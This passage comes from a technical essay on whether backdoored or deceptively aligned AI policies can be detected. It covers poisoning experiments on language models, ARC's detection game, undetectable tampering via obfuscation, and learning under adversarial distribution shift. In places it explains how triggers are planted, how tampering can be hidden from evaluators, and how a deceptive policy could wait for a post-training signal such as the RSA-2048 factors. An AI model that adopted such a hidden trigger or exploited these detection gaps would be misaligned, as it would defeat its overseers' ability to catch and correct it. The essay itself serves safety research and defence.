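Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that the 2022 work did not analyse whether outsiders could find equally strong attacks without the key. For one of its two white-box constructions, outsiders can efficiently find stronger ones, so undetectable tampering doesn't necessarily give the maker an advantage.

### Can training data plant such a condition?

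The cryptographic theorems show that a malicious maker can produce policies whose tampering no efficient evaluator can detect, but they don't show that ordinary training would ever produce such a policy. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies a common way to plant a backdoor, in which an attacker adds training examples that pair inputs meeting a secret condition with the attacker's chosen response. The attacker hopes the model will learn to give that response to new inputs that meet the condition.

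If the attack succeeds, the model gives the chosen response to almost all new inputs that meet the condition and to few others. Anyone can then test an input for the condition by checking how the model responds, so training has learned the condition from labelled examples. An evaluator with equally many labelled examples from the same distribution can run the same training and get an equally good test. The attacker can therefore plant a condition this way only if an efficient algorithm can learn it, in which case such an evaluator can learn it too.

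Suppose a policy behaves unsafely only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048. If nobody knows these factors, nobody can write a training example that contains them. An attacker could instead choose a number with known factors, but then every triggering example would contain the same two factors, and an evaluator who saw one example could read them off.

The proof assumes that the secret reaches the model only through the labels, and that the training inputs come from the same distribution the attack must work on. The attacker cannot adapt the architecture, starting weights or random numbers to the secret. The result therefore doesn't contradict Goldwasser and colleagues or Bogdanov and colleagues, whose white-box attackers tamper with the random numbers.

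Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In the easy case, the secret condition was that the number in one fixed position was at least 512. In the hard case, the model had to multiply all 16 numbers by secret weights, add the results, divide by 1,024 and check whether the remainder was at least 512. About half of all inputs met each condition, so guessing is right about half the time. The evaluator trained the same base model to answer yes or no, with as many labelled examples as the attacker had. With 10,000 triggering examples, the results were as follows.

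| Secret condition | Attacker's model, training inputs | Attacker's model, new inputs | Evaluator's model, new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 90–94% | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret weighted sum | 82–87% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

In the hard case, the attacker's model memorised many of its training examples but learned no rule that worked on new ones. With only ten triggering examples, both sides were close to chance even in the easy case. Kaneko notes that, with only 16 numbers, the important point is that the usual gradient-based training fails on the weighted sum. The experiment does not show that the sum is hard for every algorithm.

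In a second experiment, the backdoor activated only if a text contained all of k secret strings, with k from 1 to 10. As k grew, the attacker and the evaluator both needed more examples to get below 5% error. The numbers they typically needed never differed by more than one step on a scale from 30 to 10,000 examples. For three published attacks that use sentence structure, writing style or word statistics as triggers, the attacker's models reached 79% to 90% accuracy and the evaluator's reached 80% to 88%.

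### Where would the evaluator get its examples?

All of this assumes that the evaluator has labelled examples of the condition, and getting them may be the hardest part. In the experiment with lists of numbers, about half of the evaluator's examples were triggers. A company with a million ordinary invoices may have none, and a model trained on those would predict that the backdoor never responds. Kaneko's theorem shows that recovering the condition from representative examples is no harder than planting it, but it doesn't provide a way to find the first trigger or to tell whether there is a backdoor at all.

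Kaneko also tested an evaluator that was given no examples, using an existing method that searches a model for likely trigger strings. The evaluator fed the resulting texts to the backdoored model and labelled them by its responses. For one or two secret strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. For three to eight, the evaluator usually needed about one step more on the scale. With ten, most runs failed to get below 5% error even with 10,000 examples. The search also used the exact phrase the backdoor was meant to produce, which a real evaluator might not know.

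A recovered condition is also only approximate. Suppose the company blocks every invoice that seems to meet the condition but misses one trigger in ten. If the misses are independent, a fraudster who sends ten different triggers has a 65% chance of getting at least one through.

The theorem also doesn't cover a policy that adopts a condition by itself. To hide its goals, a capable model could use what it learned about RSA-2048 in training and behave well until it saw the number's factors. If it could run code, it could check them with one line. No attacker would have labelled any examples, so an evaluator would have no training set from which to relearn the condition. Neither Kaneko's proof nor the cryptographic proofs establish how likely training is to produce such a model.

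## Can an unsafe input be caught at the moment it arrives?

The evaluator cannot write an invoice that contains the factors of RSA-2048, but if a fraudster sends one, the evaluator can examine it before the assistant pays. Judging one input is less work than searching through all of them. The search is hard in the worst case even for an evaluator who has the weights. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) proves that deciding whether a ReLU network, a common type of neural network, has a trigger is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that probably contains problems harder than any in NP.

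Christiano and colleagues studied when an evaluator can recognise a trigger, given both the policy's full description and the suspicious input. They modelled this as a game between an attacker and the evaluator.

### The detection game

The functions in the game return 0 or 1 for every input, which could stand for "refuse" or "pay". The attacker knows the evaluator's method in advance.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function from the hypothesis class.
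2. A referee draws the trigger at random from this distribution.
3. The attacker sees the trigger and chooses a tampered function from the same class. The two functions must disagree at the trigger, and they may disagree on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The referee flips a coin. On heads, the evaluator receives the original function and a fresh random input. On tails, it receives the tampered function and the trigger. It must say which way the coin fell.

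The evaluator sees only one of the two functions, but it gets the full description, knows ε, and can draw as many more random inputs as it likes. If the tampered function breaks the rules, the evaluator automatically wins on tails. A class is *ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ* if some detection method wins with at least that probability against every attacker. A confidence of 1/2 is no better than guessing.

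Detection depends on the attacker committing to the original function before the referee draws the trigger. In the earlier example of functions that output 1 on exactly one input, an attacker who already knew the trigger could leave the evaluator guessing by moving the 1 away from the trigger. This changes only two of the 2^n answers on n-bit inputs, and the class has a VC dimension of 1, so neither a tiny ε nor a simple class would help the evaluator.

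Under the actual rules, the evaluator wins this example easily. If the attacker puts the original function's 1 at input a, the only function in the class that disagrees with it at a different trigger t is the one that outputs 1 at t. The evaluator can therefore raise an alarm whenever the function outputs 1 on the given input. It makes a mistake only if the referee draws a, which has a probability of about one in a trillion for 40-bit inputs.

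*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) analyses attacks under a fixed distribution. It points out that the attacker in this game is stronger because it chooses the distribution, but weaker because it has no influence over the trigger.

### How small must the change be?

Christiano and colleagues prove that an evaluator with unlimited computing time can achieve a confidence of at most max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)), and that this bound is attainable. Here d is the VC dimension of the class, and Θ hides a constant factor. Detection is therefore reliable if ε is much smaller than 1/d, but an attacker who may change more than that can defeat every method.

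The proof also gives explicit constants. For a class with VC dimension d, no method can guarantee a confidence above 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, and one method guarantees at least 1 − 15dε, except that neither limit falls below 1/2. When d = 100, the best confidence that can be guaranteed is therefore between 1 − 1500ε and 1 − 49.5ε, with the same floor of 1/2 on both limits.

| Share of inputs the attacker may change (ε) | No method guarantees more than | One method guarantees at least |
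|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50.5% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95.05% | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.5% | 85% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.95% | 98.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.995% | 99.85% |

The constants are illustrative, since the theorem only determines how confidence scales with dε. In the second row, for example, the true value could be anywhere between 50% and 95%.

The upper limit comes from an attack on a shattered set, here 100 inputs on which the class can produce every pattern of answers. The attacker gives 99 of the inputs a probability of ε each and puts the remaining probability on the last one. It chooses the original answers on the 99 inputs by coin flips. If the trigger is one of these inputs, the attacker flips only the answer there. The answers are equally random whether or not one was flipped, so the evaluator can only guess. The input is one of the 99 with probability 99ε, and in those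 cases the evaluator guesses wrong half the time.

The evaluator can win when ε is small by predicting the original function's output on the input and raising an alarm if the function it received gives a different output. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth had already devised a suitable predictor. After seeing m − 1 random inputs with their correct outputs, it errs on the next random input with probability at most d/m, for any distribution and any true function in the class.

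The evaluator has to get its examples from a function that may have been tampered with. Using more examples improves the prediction but also makes it more likely that the attacker changed the answer to one of them. Christiano and colleagues set the number of examples per batch, m, at about 1/(5ε), so that a batch includes a changed answer at most 20% of the time. The evaluator then makes many predictions for the same input, each from a fresh batch, and takes a majority vote.

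With r votes, the chance that changed answers affect at least a quarter of the batches is at most e^(−r/200), which is below 1% for 1,000 votes. Voting cannot remove the predictor's own errors in the same way, because an input that is hard to predict from one batch may be hard to predict from all of them. But on average these errors affect at most a share d/m of the votes, so the chance that they make a quarter of the votes wrong is at most 4d/m. On heads, a false alarm requires half the votes to be wrong, and the chance of that is at most 2d/m. Averaging the two cases gives 3d/m, which is less than 15dε.

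Suppose the invoice assistant belongs to a class with VC dimension 100 and the attacker may change one answer in 100,000. Each vote then uses 20,000 invoices, so 1,000 votes use 20 million. With enough votes, the evaluator misses at most about 2% of random triggers and raises a false alarm on at most 1% of ordinary invoices. The false-alarm limit also holds for ordinary invoices sent to the tampered assistant, because the tampered function is also in the class. Out of a million invoices, an accountant might have to check 10,000 false alarms, rather than every invoice, to catch most of the ten or so on which the assistant's answer had changed.

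### Drawing a nearby function instead of learning a new one

The voting method works because a tampered function has to be unusual for its class when ε is far below 1/d, and relearning from a few examples produces a more typical one. Christiano and colleagues describe another way to get a more typical function. The evaluator draws a random function from the class, strongly favouring those that rarely disagree with the one it received, and flags the input if the two functions disagree on it.

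The method draws a function at random from the class, after multiplying each function's prior weight by e^(−mD), where D is the share of inputs on which that function disagrees with the one received. Tampering with a share ε of answers changes any function's chance of selection by a factor of at most e^(2mε). If m is around 1/ε, the draw therefore depends little on whether anyone tampered, and with a suitable prior the drawn function still usually gives the original answer. The confidence is 1 − O(dε log(1/(dε))), slightly worse than with voting.

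The evaluator needs only one draw and does not have to learn anything from scratch. For a neural network, Christiano and colleagues suggest approximating the draw by randomly changing the weights.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) presents a practical detector close to this idea. The detector samples many sets of weights near the trained ones and records how the loss changes on the new input and on a small set of trusted inputs. If the losses rise and fall together, the policy probably handles the new input in its usual way. A backdoor should break this pattern, because it has to depend on changes to the weights that barely affect normal behaviour. On language models with several kinds of planted backdoor, the detector consistently reached an area under the ROC curve of at least 0.98. But it needs trusted inputs that cover the policy's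 normal behaviour, and the VC theorem gives no guarantee for it. Other detectors that compare a policy's internal features with normal ones have had more varied results. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* reports high accuracy on some tasks, but no detector worked across all models and tasks.

### What can an evaluator do in a reasonable time?

The predictor in the voting proof takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues therefore call a class *efficiently defendable* if a detection method can reach any confidence 1 − δ in time polynomial in the input length n and in 1/δ. The attacker's ε must be below a threshold that is one over a polynomial in n and 1/δ, because with a larger ε even unlimited time would not help.

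Any class that is efficiently learnable in the PAC sense is efficiently defendable, since the evaluator can use the efficient learner to produce the votes. The converse is false, at least if all programs can consult a shared random function. Suppose a class contains 2^n functions, and each function's answer to each input is an independent coin flip read from the shared random function. No efficient learner can predict these answers. But any two of the functions disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no legal way to tamper, and an evaluator who never raises an alarm wins.

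Detection is trivial there, so Christiano and colleagues add a version in which each function may have one exception, written in its description. The attacker can now change a single answer. The evaluator checks whether the input is the exception listed in the description, while the rest of the function remains as hard to learn as before. This class is contrived, and in 2024 they had no natural example of a class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. They proposed Boolean circuits of logarithmic depth as a candidate.

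### Hiding the change even from someone who holds the trigger

For Boolean circuits of any polynomial size, no efficient evaluator can do noticeably better than guessing, given two standard cryptographic assumptions. The attack uses two tools:

- A *puncturable pseudorandom function* uses a secret key to give each input a bit that looks like a coin flip to anyone without the key. From the full key, its owner can make a reduced key that gives the right bit on every input except one, and leaves the bit at that input looking random.
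- An *indistinguishability obfuscator* scrambles a program without changing its behaviour. If two programs of the same size behave identically, nobody can efficiently tell which of them a scrambled version came from.

The attacker's original function is a scrambled program that contains the full key. After seeing the trigger, the attacker writes a second program with a reduced key that works on every input except the trigger. The attacker adds the wrong bit for the trigger as a special case, then scrambles this program too.

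Comparing both programs with a third shows why the evaluator cannot tell them apart. The third program contains the reduced key and the *right* bit for the trigger. It behaves exactly like the original, so scrambling hides the difference between them. It differs from the tampered program only in the one stored bit, and an evaluator without the full key cannot tell whether that bit is right. An efficient evaluator would therefore have to break one of the two tools to distinguish the original from the tampered program.

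The original and tampered functions disagree on only one of the 2^n inputs, so an evaluator with unlimited time would almost always win, and the obstacle is purely computational. An evaluator with the full key doesn't face this obstacle, because they can calculate the right bit for the input and compare it with the program's answer. Kaneko notes that this attacker chooses the function directly, which someone who can only poison training data never does.

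### Catching a trigger by the path it takes

Decision trees show that an evaluator can sometimes do much better by looking at how a function computes its answer. A *decision tree* checks one bit of the input at a time, using each result to choose the next bit, until it reaches a leaf that contains the answer. A tree must check all 40 bits to treat a single 40-bit reference code differently from all others. The evaluator can therefore count the bits the tree checks on an input and raise an alarm if there are too many.

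Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, all inputs are equally likely, and the evaluator wants 99% confidence. The evaluator should then raise an alarm whenever an input goes through 17 or more checks. Fewer than one in 100,000 random inputs reach any given leaf that deep, so all such leaves of the original tree together cause false alarms on less than 1% of inputs.

Suppose the original tree checks a bits of the trigger and the tampered tree checks b bits. A random input matches the trigger on all of these bits with probability at least 2^−(a+b), and on every such input the two trees give the same conflicting answers as they do on the trigger. This probability therefore cannot exceed ε. If ε is below one in ten billion, a + b must be at least 34. Because the trigger is random and the attacker chose the original tree before seeing it, a is at most 16 with at least 99% probability. In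 that case, the tampered tree checks at least 18 bits, which is enough to set off the alarm.

This method runs the tree once and needs no other inputs. Learning-based detection is much slower, though it also takes polynomial time for these trees, because an efficient learner can choose its own queries and the evaluator can answer them by running the tree. But the quick method works only if the attacker changes a smaller fraction of inputs. For 40-bit inputs, counting all possible trees with 1,000 leaves shows that their VC dimension is at most about 8,300, so the voting method with unlimited time would give 99% confidence even if the attacker changed as many as one input in 12 million.

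The quick method also assumes that every bit is an independent coin flip, but the bits of real invoices are not. If two bits always agree in practice, checking both makes a path longer without making inputs less likely to follow it.

Christiano and colleagues call a defence *mechanistic* if it uses the structure of the computation in this way. An example by Thomas Read shows that the idea can be difficult to extend to other functions. One formula outputs 1 if its last two bits are both 1. A tampered version gives a different answer only on a trigger input, where every bit is 1 except the last. Written in the obvious way, the tampered formula contains a part that switches on only if every bit before the last is 1, so an evaluator watching for rare events would notice it. But Read found an equivalent formula in which, on random inputs, every gate receives each combination of input values at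 least one time in eight, so no single gate shows anything unusual when the trigger arrives. An evaluator would have to rewrite the formula to detect the anomaly.

### Is a misaligned policy like a tampered one?

Christiano and colleagues wanted a model of *deceptive alignment*, the possibility that a policy behaves well in training so that it can pursue other ends later. In this analogy, the game's distribution stands for the training inputs, the original function for a fully cooperative policy, the tampered function for the deceptive one, and the trigger for an input on which the deceptive policy stops cooperating. The training process takes the place of the attacker. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where the research was done, acknowledges a basic tension in the analogy. An unrestricted attacker always wins, but any particular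 restriction may be unrealistic.

It is reasonable to expect ε to be small compared with 1/d, as the limit requires. The VC dimension of a neural network is roughly comparable to its number of parameters, and ARC assumes that developers increase the amount of training data in proportion. If a deceptive policy departed from the cooperative one on a share of inputs much larger than 1/d, these departures would come up repeatedly in training and be corrected.

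If N fresh random examples show no departure, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence that ε is at most 3/N. For the voting guarantee to then give 99% detection confidence, N must be about 4,500 times d. A method that achieved the theorem's upper limit would still need N to be about 150 times d. For a network with a VC dimension of one billion, that means between 150 billion and 4.5 trillion examples. ARC points out that neural networks often learn from far fewer examples than VC theory suggests, and a detector based on learning would share this advantage.

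The analogy is weaker for the cooperative policy. An honest version of a contractor's backdoored model existed, or could have, but when training produces a deceptive policy, nobody ever had a cooperative one. The voting method doesn't need a copy of the cooperative policy, but it does need relearning to produce one. ARC considers this doubtful, because the process that made the first policy deceptive may do the same to its replacements. Other ways of finding a more "normal" function could fail similarly, because a general strategy of pursuing a goal may be simpler than a collection of cooperative habits.

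A cooperative policy can also have rare special cases. Suppose a safe assistant refuses one unusual kind of fraudulent invoice that looks ordinary, and a misaligned version pays it. The misaligned version behaves more regularly, so a detector that looks for strange exceptions would not flag it. The order of moves rules out this attack, in which the attacker removes an exception instead of adding one, but nothing in ordinary training does.

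### Would a real trigger be random?

The random trigger is the least realistic part of the game. It comes from the same distribution as the ordinary inputs, and the attacker must be able to build a tampered function for almost any trigger the referee might draw. A deceptive policy needs only one set of triggers, which would be inputs that suggest training is over, such as a date after release or an invoice containing the factors of RSA-2048. Those inputs may never occur in training.

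A deceptive policy fixed in advance departs from the cooperative policy on inputs with a total probability of at most ε in training. The voting method may miss triggers with a total probability of up to about 20dε. It could therefore miss all of this policy's triggers without contradicting the theorem, which guarantees only that a detector works for most triggers in the distribution.

Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about mechanistic defences. If a policy contains a mechanism that infers training has ended, that mechanism should be active on a trigger and inactive on most other inputs, and a detector might pick up the activation. This would work well for a policy that checks for the factors of RSA-2048, since an ordinary invoice never passes that check. It would work less well for a policy that evaluates on every invoice whether cooperating still serves its goals, because the same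 mechanism is active every time and only its output changes. A harmless novelty, such as the first invoice in a new currency, could produce more unusual internal activity than a deliberate betrayal.

The obfuscation result is also relevant, though nobody expects ordinary training to produce a scrambled pseudorandom function. Trained networks are already hard to understand, and a policy could be obscure enough to hide a trigger without any cryptography. But developers can observe training, while the evaluator in the game never sees how the attacker built the tampered function. Hilton (2024), in a talk also called *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, suggested examining the training data and the model during training to see when the backdoor is inserted.

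ARC proposed several changes that might make the game more realistic. One would require the original function to be learned from a dataset. Another would let the attacker choose the trigger, provided it met some formal condition that takes a lot of computation to check, which would bring the game closer to the factoring example. A third would limit the attacker's computing time. A fourth would model observing training by requiring the attacker to show the evaluator a record of its computations.

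By 2026 ARC had made little progress on detecting anomalies at run time. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a post on ARC's website by one of its researchers, describes the aim as recognising when a policy's output looks good for the wrong reasons. According to the post, nobody has turned this into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and the work is "mostly on the back burner" while ARC tries to explain why models perform well. In the worst case, obfuscation could make the finished weights impossible to analyse, so ARC plans to record structure as training adds it.

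Christiano returned to lead ARC that year. In *Returning to ARC*, he writes that when a model fails, there is still no way to tell from its activations that something has gone wrong. The detector by Keenan and colleagues does flag many planted triggers, so Christiano's claim is probably about failures in general, including ones nobody planted. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers obsolete.

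## What can be guaranteed when an adversary chooses the inputs?

In the detection game, a referee drew the trigger at random, but a fraudster would choose it. Learning theorists study this situation by treating the evaluator as a learner. Every input has a true label, safe or unsafe, depending on whether the assistant handles it correctly. An accountant labels the invoices in the tests, and the evaluator uses them to learn a rule for labelling the invoices in use, where an adversary picks the distribution and nobody supplies labels. (Papers in this field call the first distribution the training distribution and the second, confusingly, the test distribution.)

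Any guarantee requires that an input have the same label in tests and in use, and that the evaluator know a hypothesis class that contains the true labelling or comes close to it. If an assistant behaves well only when it sees the test mailbox, the same invoice has one label in tests and another in use. Counting the mailbox as part of the input fixes this, but then every input in use differs from every tested one. The evaluator can judge the inputs in use only if the class excludes labellings that depend on the mailbox.

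### Why the evaluator must be able to abstain

Suppose the learned rule mislabels only one test invoice in 1,000. A fraudster who finds a bad invoice that the rule labels safe can send copies of it until the rule mislabels almost every invoice it receives. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, point out that this defeats any learner that must label every input, even if the class has a low VC dimension. The same failure can happen without an adversary. A system trained to read lung scans before 2019 may miss the signs of COVID-19, which will appear often in its inputs during a pandemic.

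The evaluator therefore needs *abstention*, the option of declining to judge an input, for example by passing the invoice to an accountant. It also needs to see a batch of unlabelled inputs from actual use before it decides when to abstain. Otherwise, the fraudster only has to find a mistake that the abstention rule misses too. In a batch, a thousand near-copies of an invoice stand out, even if each looks normal by itself. The company could collect the batch by holding each day's invoices until the evening.

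Goldwasser and colleagues tried this with a classifier trained on eight handwritten lower-case letters. For each letter, they found one image that the classifier got wrong and made 3,000 copies of it, each with a tiny change to a single pixel. These copies made up half of the inputs in use. SelectiveNet, a leading system for classification with abstention, got the copies wrong because it sets its rule for abstaining without any data from use. When the new inputs were capital letters instead, its error rate was below 1%. A simpler method trained a second model to distinguish test inputs from inputs in use, and rejected any input that was clearly from use. With a suitable cut-off, it made few errors in both cases and rejected few ordinary letters.

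### Errors on new inputs, rejections on old ones

Goldwasser and colleagues propose a model called *PQ learning*, named after the test distribution P and the use distribution Q. The learner receives n labelled inputs from P and n unlabelled inputs from Q. It outputs a rule and a set of inputs on which to apply the rule, and it rejects all other inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of inputs from Q that it accepts and mislabels plus the share of inputs from P that it rejects must be at most ε.

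The limit applies to rejections on the old distribution because no fixed limit is possible for rejections in use. If the inputs in use have nothing in common with the tests, the learner may have to reject all of them. The rejection rate in use can exceed the rate in tests by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions, since that distance is the most by which the probability of any event can differ between them. In the invoice example this distance is 0.2, so a learner that rejects 1% of test invoices rejects at most 21% of invoices in use.

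The density ratio gives a better limit here if invoices of the same type look alike in tests and in use. Domestic invoices and those from familiar foreign suppliers are at most 2.5 times as common in use as in tests, so the ones the learner rejects make up at most 2.5% of all invoices in use. Even if the learner also rejects every invoice from new foreign suppliers, the accountant has to check at most 7.5% of invoices.

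### How Rejectron works

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, *Rejectron*, looks for rules that fit the tests equally well but disagree about the inputs in use.

1. Choose a rule h from the class that gives the right label on every tested input.
2. Search the class for a rival rule that agrees with h on every tested input and disagrees with it on as many as possible of the unrejected inputs from use.
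3. If the rival disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the inputs from use, reject every input on which the two rules differ, and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and apply h to everything not yet rejected.

Each round rejects more than a share ε of the inputs from use, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. An ordinary training algorithm can do the search in step 2 if it always finds a rule with the fewest possible errors. Its training data contain every tested input n + 1 times with h's label, and every unrejected input from use once with the opposite of h's label. Disagreeing with h on a single tested input then adds more errors than the rival could avoid by disagreeing with h on all the inputs from use.

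Suppose the assistant fails on payments within some unknown interval, which may be empty. The evaluator has tested payments of 100, 250, 400, 420, 700 and 900 euros, and only those of 400 and 420 were unsafe. The interval therefore includes everything from 400 to 420, starts somewhere between 250 and 400, and ends somewhere between 420 and 700. The evaluator can avoid all errors by declining to classify payments in the two ranges where the interval may start or end.

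If all six tests came out safe, a failure interval could lie in any gap between tests. Suppose ten payments then arrive in use: 120, 180, 300, 510, 520, 530, 540, 560, 720 and 950 euros. With ε = 0.2, Rejectron starts from the rule that every payment is safe, then looks for the possible failure interval that covers the most payments. That interval covers the five payments from 510 to 560, which is half of the batch, so Rejectron rejects them. Among the remaining payments, the largest possible failure interval covers only 120 and 180. That is no more than 20% of the batch, so the algorithm stops and calls the remaining payments safe. At most two of these can be wrong, because a failure interval that contains no tested payment must fit inside a single gap.

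The general proof uses the same idea. The true rule is in the class and agrees with h on every tested input, so it is a possible rival. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the accepted inputs from use, Rejectron could not have stopped. Rejectron is also unlikely to reject many inputs from the test distribution, because it never rejects a tested input, and a simple enough region that contains none of n random tests probably has a low probability under that distribution. A version of the guarantee holds even against an adversary who knows h and the algorithm and can replace any number of inputs in the batch.

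This helps with hidden triggers that no tester could find. If the assistant fails on at most one reference code out of 2^40, the class has a VC dimension of 1. Rejectron rejects that code once it appears in more than a fraction ε of the invoices in a batch, but a fraudster who sends it only once still gets paid. Step 2 may take too long if the triggers share a condition, such as containing the factors of a large number, because the search has to discover that condition.

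### The price of an arbitrary shift

Rejectron's error and rejection rates are both of order √(d/n), ignoring logarithms, where d is the VC dimension and n is the number of labelled tests. Without a shift, ordinary learning achieves d/n. With d = 10 and 10,000 tests, these rates are about 0.03 and 0.001. The proved guarantee is much weaker because of its constants, and at this size, with 95% confidence, it allows up to 57% errors in use and 29% rejections in tests. Reducing these limits to 2% and 1% takes about 14 million labelled tests and as many unlabelled inputs from use.

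Better algorithms could improve the constants but not the square root. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes, every learner's errors and rejections add up to at least a constant times √(d/n), however many unlabelled inputs it has. For example, suppose 316 rare kinds of invoice each make up one in 10,000 tests, but in use only these kinds occur, all equally often. Ten of them are unsafe, but nobody knows which. After 10,000 tests, about 116 kinds have not appeared, including 3.7 of the unsafe ones on average. A learner that rejects all 116 rejects 1.2% of the test distribution. One that calls them all safe is wrong on 1.2% of invoices in use. Rejecting only some of them gives the same total of errors and rejections. If invoices in use had the same distribution as the tests, calling all 116 kinds safe would be wrong on only 0.04% of invoices.

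The guarantee becomes much worse if no rule in the class fits the labels exactly. If the best rule disagrees with the labels on up to a share η of inputs, both in tests and in use, no learner can guarantee that errors and rejections add up to less than √(η/8). Rejectron comes within a constant factor of this limit. Suppose ten kinds of invoice each make up 1% of tests and 10% of use. One kind is unsafe, but the accountant labelled it safe throughout the tests, so η is 1%. Rejecting all ten kinds would reject every invoice in use, while accepting them all would give an error rate of 10%, ten times the share of tests that were mislabelled.

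### Accepting or refusing a whole distribution

An evaluator could also judge the new market as a whole. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) introduced TDS learning, in which the learner sees labelled tests and unlabelled inputs from use. It then either rejects the distribution of inputs in use or accepts it and outputs a rule. If it accepts, the rule's error rate in use must be at most ε. If the test inputs and the inputs in use have the same distribution, it must accept. Both conditions must hold with probability at least 1 − δ.

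Acceptance guarantees a limit on the average error rate over the inputs from use. For this, the evaluator only needs to know that the rules consistent with the test results rarely disagree on those inputs. It doesn't need an upper bound on the total variation distance between the test and use distributions, which no classifier could provide. The learner may still reject a set of inputs that differs harmlessly from the tests, and a set it accepts can contain a few inputs that the rule gets wrong.

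The best understood case is a *halfspace*, a rule that computes a weighted sum of an input's d numerical features and marks the input unsafe if the sum exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is zero and the features of the test inputs follow independent normal distributions with mean zero. The labelled tests then narrow down the weights until the remaining candidates disagree only in a thin wedge around the boundary. The learner accepts if few of the inputs seen in use fall into this wedge. It doesn't matter how the adversary distributes the other inputs, because their labels are certain. The procedure runs in polynomial time.

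The method fails if the threshold is so high that nearly every test comes out safe, because the tests then provide very little information about the weights. In this case, Klivans and colleagues average the features, and products of up to about log(1/ε) of them, over the inputs from use. If these averages match those in the tests, a halfspace that is almost always safe in tests must also be almost always safe in use, so the learner can accept and label everything safe.

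So the case an evaluator hopes for, a clean test record, is also the one that takes a lot of computation. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan proved in *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift* (2024) that this computation is largely unavoidable for *statistical query* algorithms, which learn about the data only through approximate averages. These include gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks. In the proof, the inputs seen in deployment look exactly like the tests except in one hidden direction, where some of them lie far out. The simpler averages still match, so the algorithm has to check a very large number of complicated ones.

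| Which inputs are unsafe | Test distribution | Time to learn and certify a rule |
|---|---|---|
| A halfspace with threshold zero | Gaussian | Polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| Any halfspace | Gaussian | d^O(log(1/ε)), which is close to the lower limit |
| Inputs in two halfspaces at once, with both labels common in tests | Gaussian | At least about d^Ω(log(1/ε)) |
| A monotone rule | Uniform over d yes/no features | At least 2^Ω(d) |

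The lower bounds for halfspaces assume that ε is very small, below about 1/d⁴. A rule is monotone if adding another risk factor never makes an unsafe input safe. Without a shift, learners need only about 2^√d time for monotone rules. With 100 features, and ignoring constants, that is 2^10 steps compared with 2^100.

These efficient algorithms need a well-behaved test distribution. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that efficient learning is probably impossible without one, even for a halfspace. The proof converts any TDS learner that works for every test distribution into a PQ learner. If the TDS learner accepts, its rule can be used on every input. If it refuses, it has detected a difference between the training and test distributions, which yields a weak test for which distribution an input came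 from. The conversion uses such tests to divide the inputs into regions, repeating until each region either has an acceptable rule or comes almost entirely from one distribution. Earlier work showed that PQ learning is hard for halfspaces, so TDS learning that works for every test distribution is hard for them too.

An evaluator has two ways around this. It often designs its own tests, so it may be able to draw them from a convenient distribution, and it can also choose individual questions. Klivans and colleagues show that a learner can PQ-learn halfspaces efficiently for any pair of distributions if it can request labels for inputs of its choice before seeing any inputs from deployment.

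### Extensions to neural networks and imperfect classes

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gives the first efficient TDS algorithms for predicting quantities, such as the loss from a payment, that are close to the output of a neural network. Their algorithm builds a set of features from samples of the test inputs and the inputs from use, then compares how the two samples spread out in those features. For networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid (smooth, S-shaped) units, it runs in polynomial time if the test inputs are bounded and extreme feature values are rare enough. For deeper networks with more general units, the running time is exponential in 1/ε and in the size of the first layer, and it grows even faster with depth. These results are far from covering a language model. They also assume a limit on how large the true values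 in use can be, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that some such limit is necessary.

If the class fits only approximately, the guarantee depends on λ, the smallest sum of error rate in tests and error rate in use that any single rule in the class achieves. In general, no TDS learner can guarantee an error rate much below λ. Calculating λ requires labels from use, which the evaluator doesn't have, so the evaluator cannot tell from the data whether λ is so large that acceptance means little.

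The usual guarantee also adds the best error rate any rule achieves in tests. If the best rule errs on 1% of inputs and nothing has shifted, λ is 2% and the guarantee is 3% + ε, although an ordinary learner could achieve 1% + ε. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) removes the extra term, which reduces the guarantee to 2% + ε in this example. The learner has to meet a stricter condition, *shift multiaccuracy*, which doesn't involve labels from use. For every rule in the class, the share of inputs in use on which the learner's output disagrees with the rule must be at most the rule's error rate in tests plus ε.

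Modified versions of the existing algorithms can meet the stricter condition about as fast as the originals achieve the older guarantee. With Gaussian tests and halfspaces that fit only approximately, both take at most about d^O(1/ε²) time. Stavropoulos also proves that statistical query algorithms need at least d^Ω(1/ε) time to meet the stricter condition. The only known lower bound for the older guarantee is much weaker, about d^Ω(log(1/ε)), so it remains open whether that guarantee is easier to achieve.

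### Inputs that arrive one at a time

PQ and TDS learners both need a batch of inputs from deployment. If the assistant must decide on each invoice as it arrives, an adversary can choose every invoice based on everything that has happened so far. In the standard model of *online learning*, the learner predicts each label, then sees the true label, and we count its mistakes.

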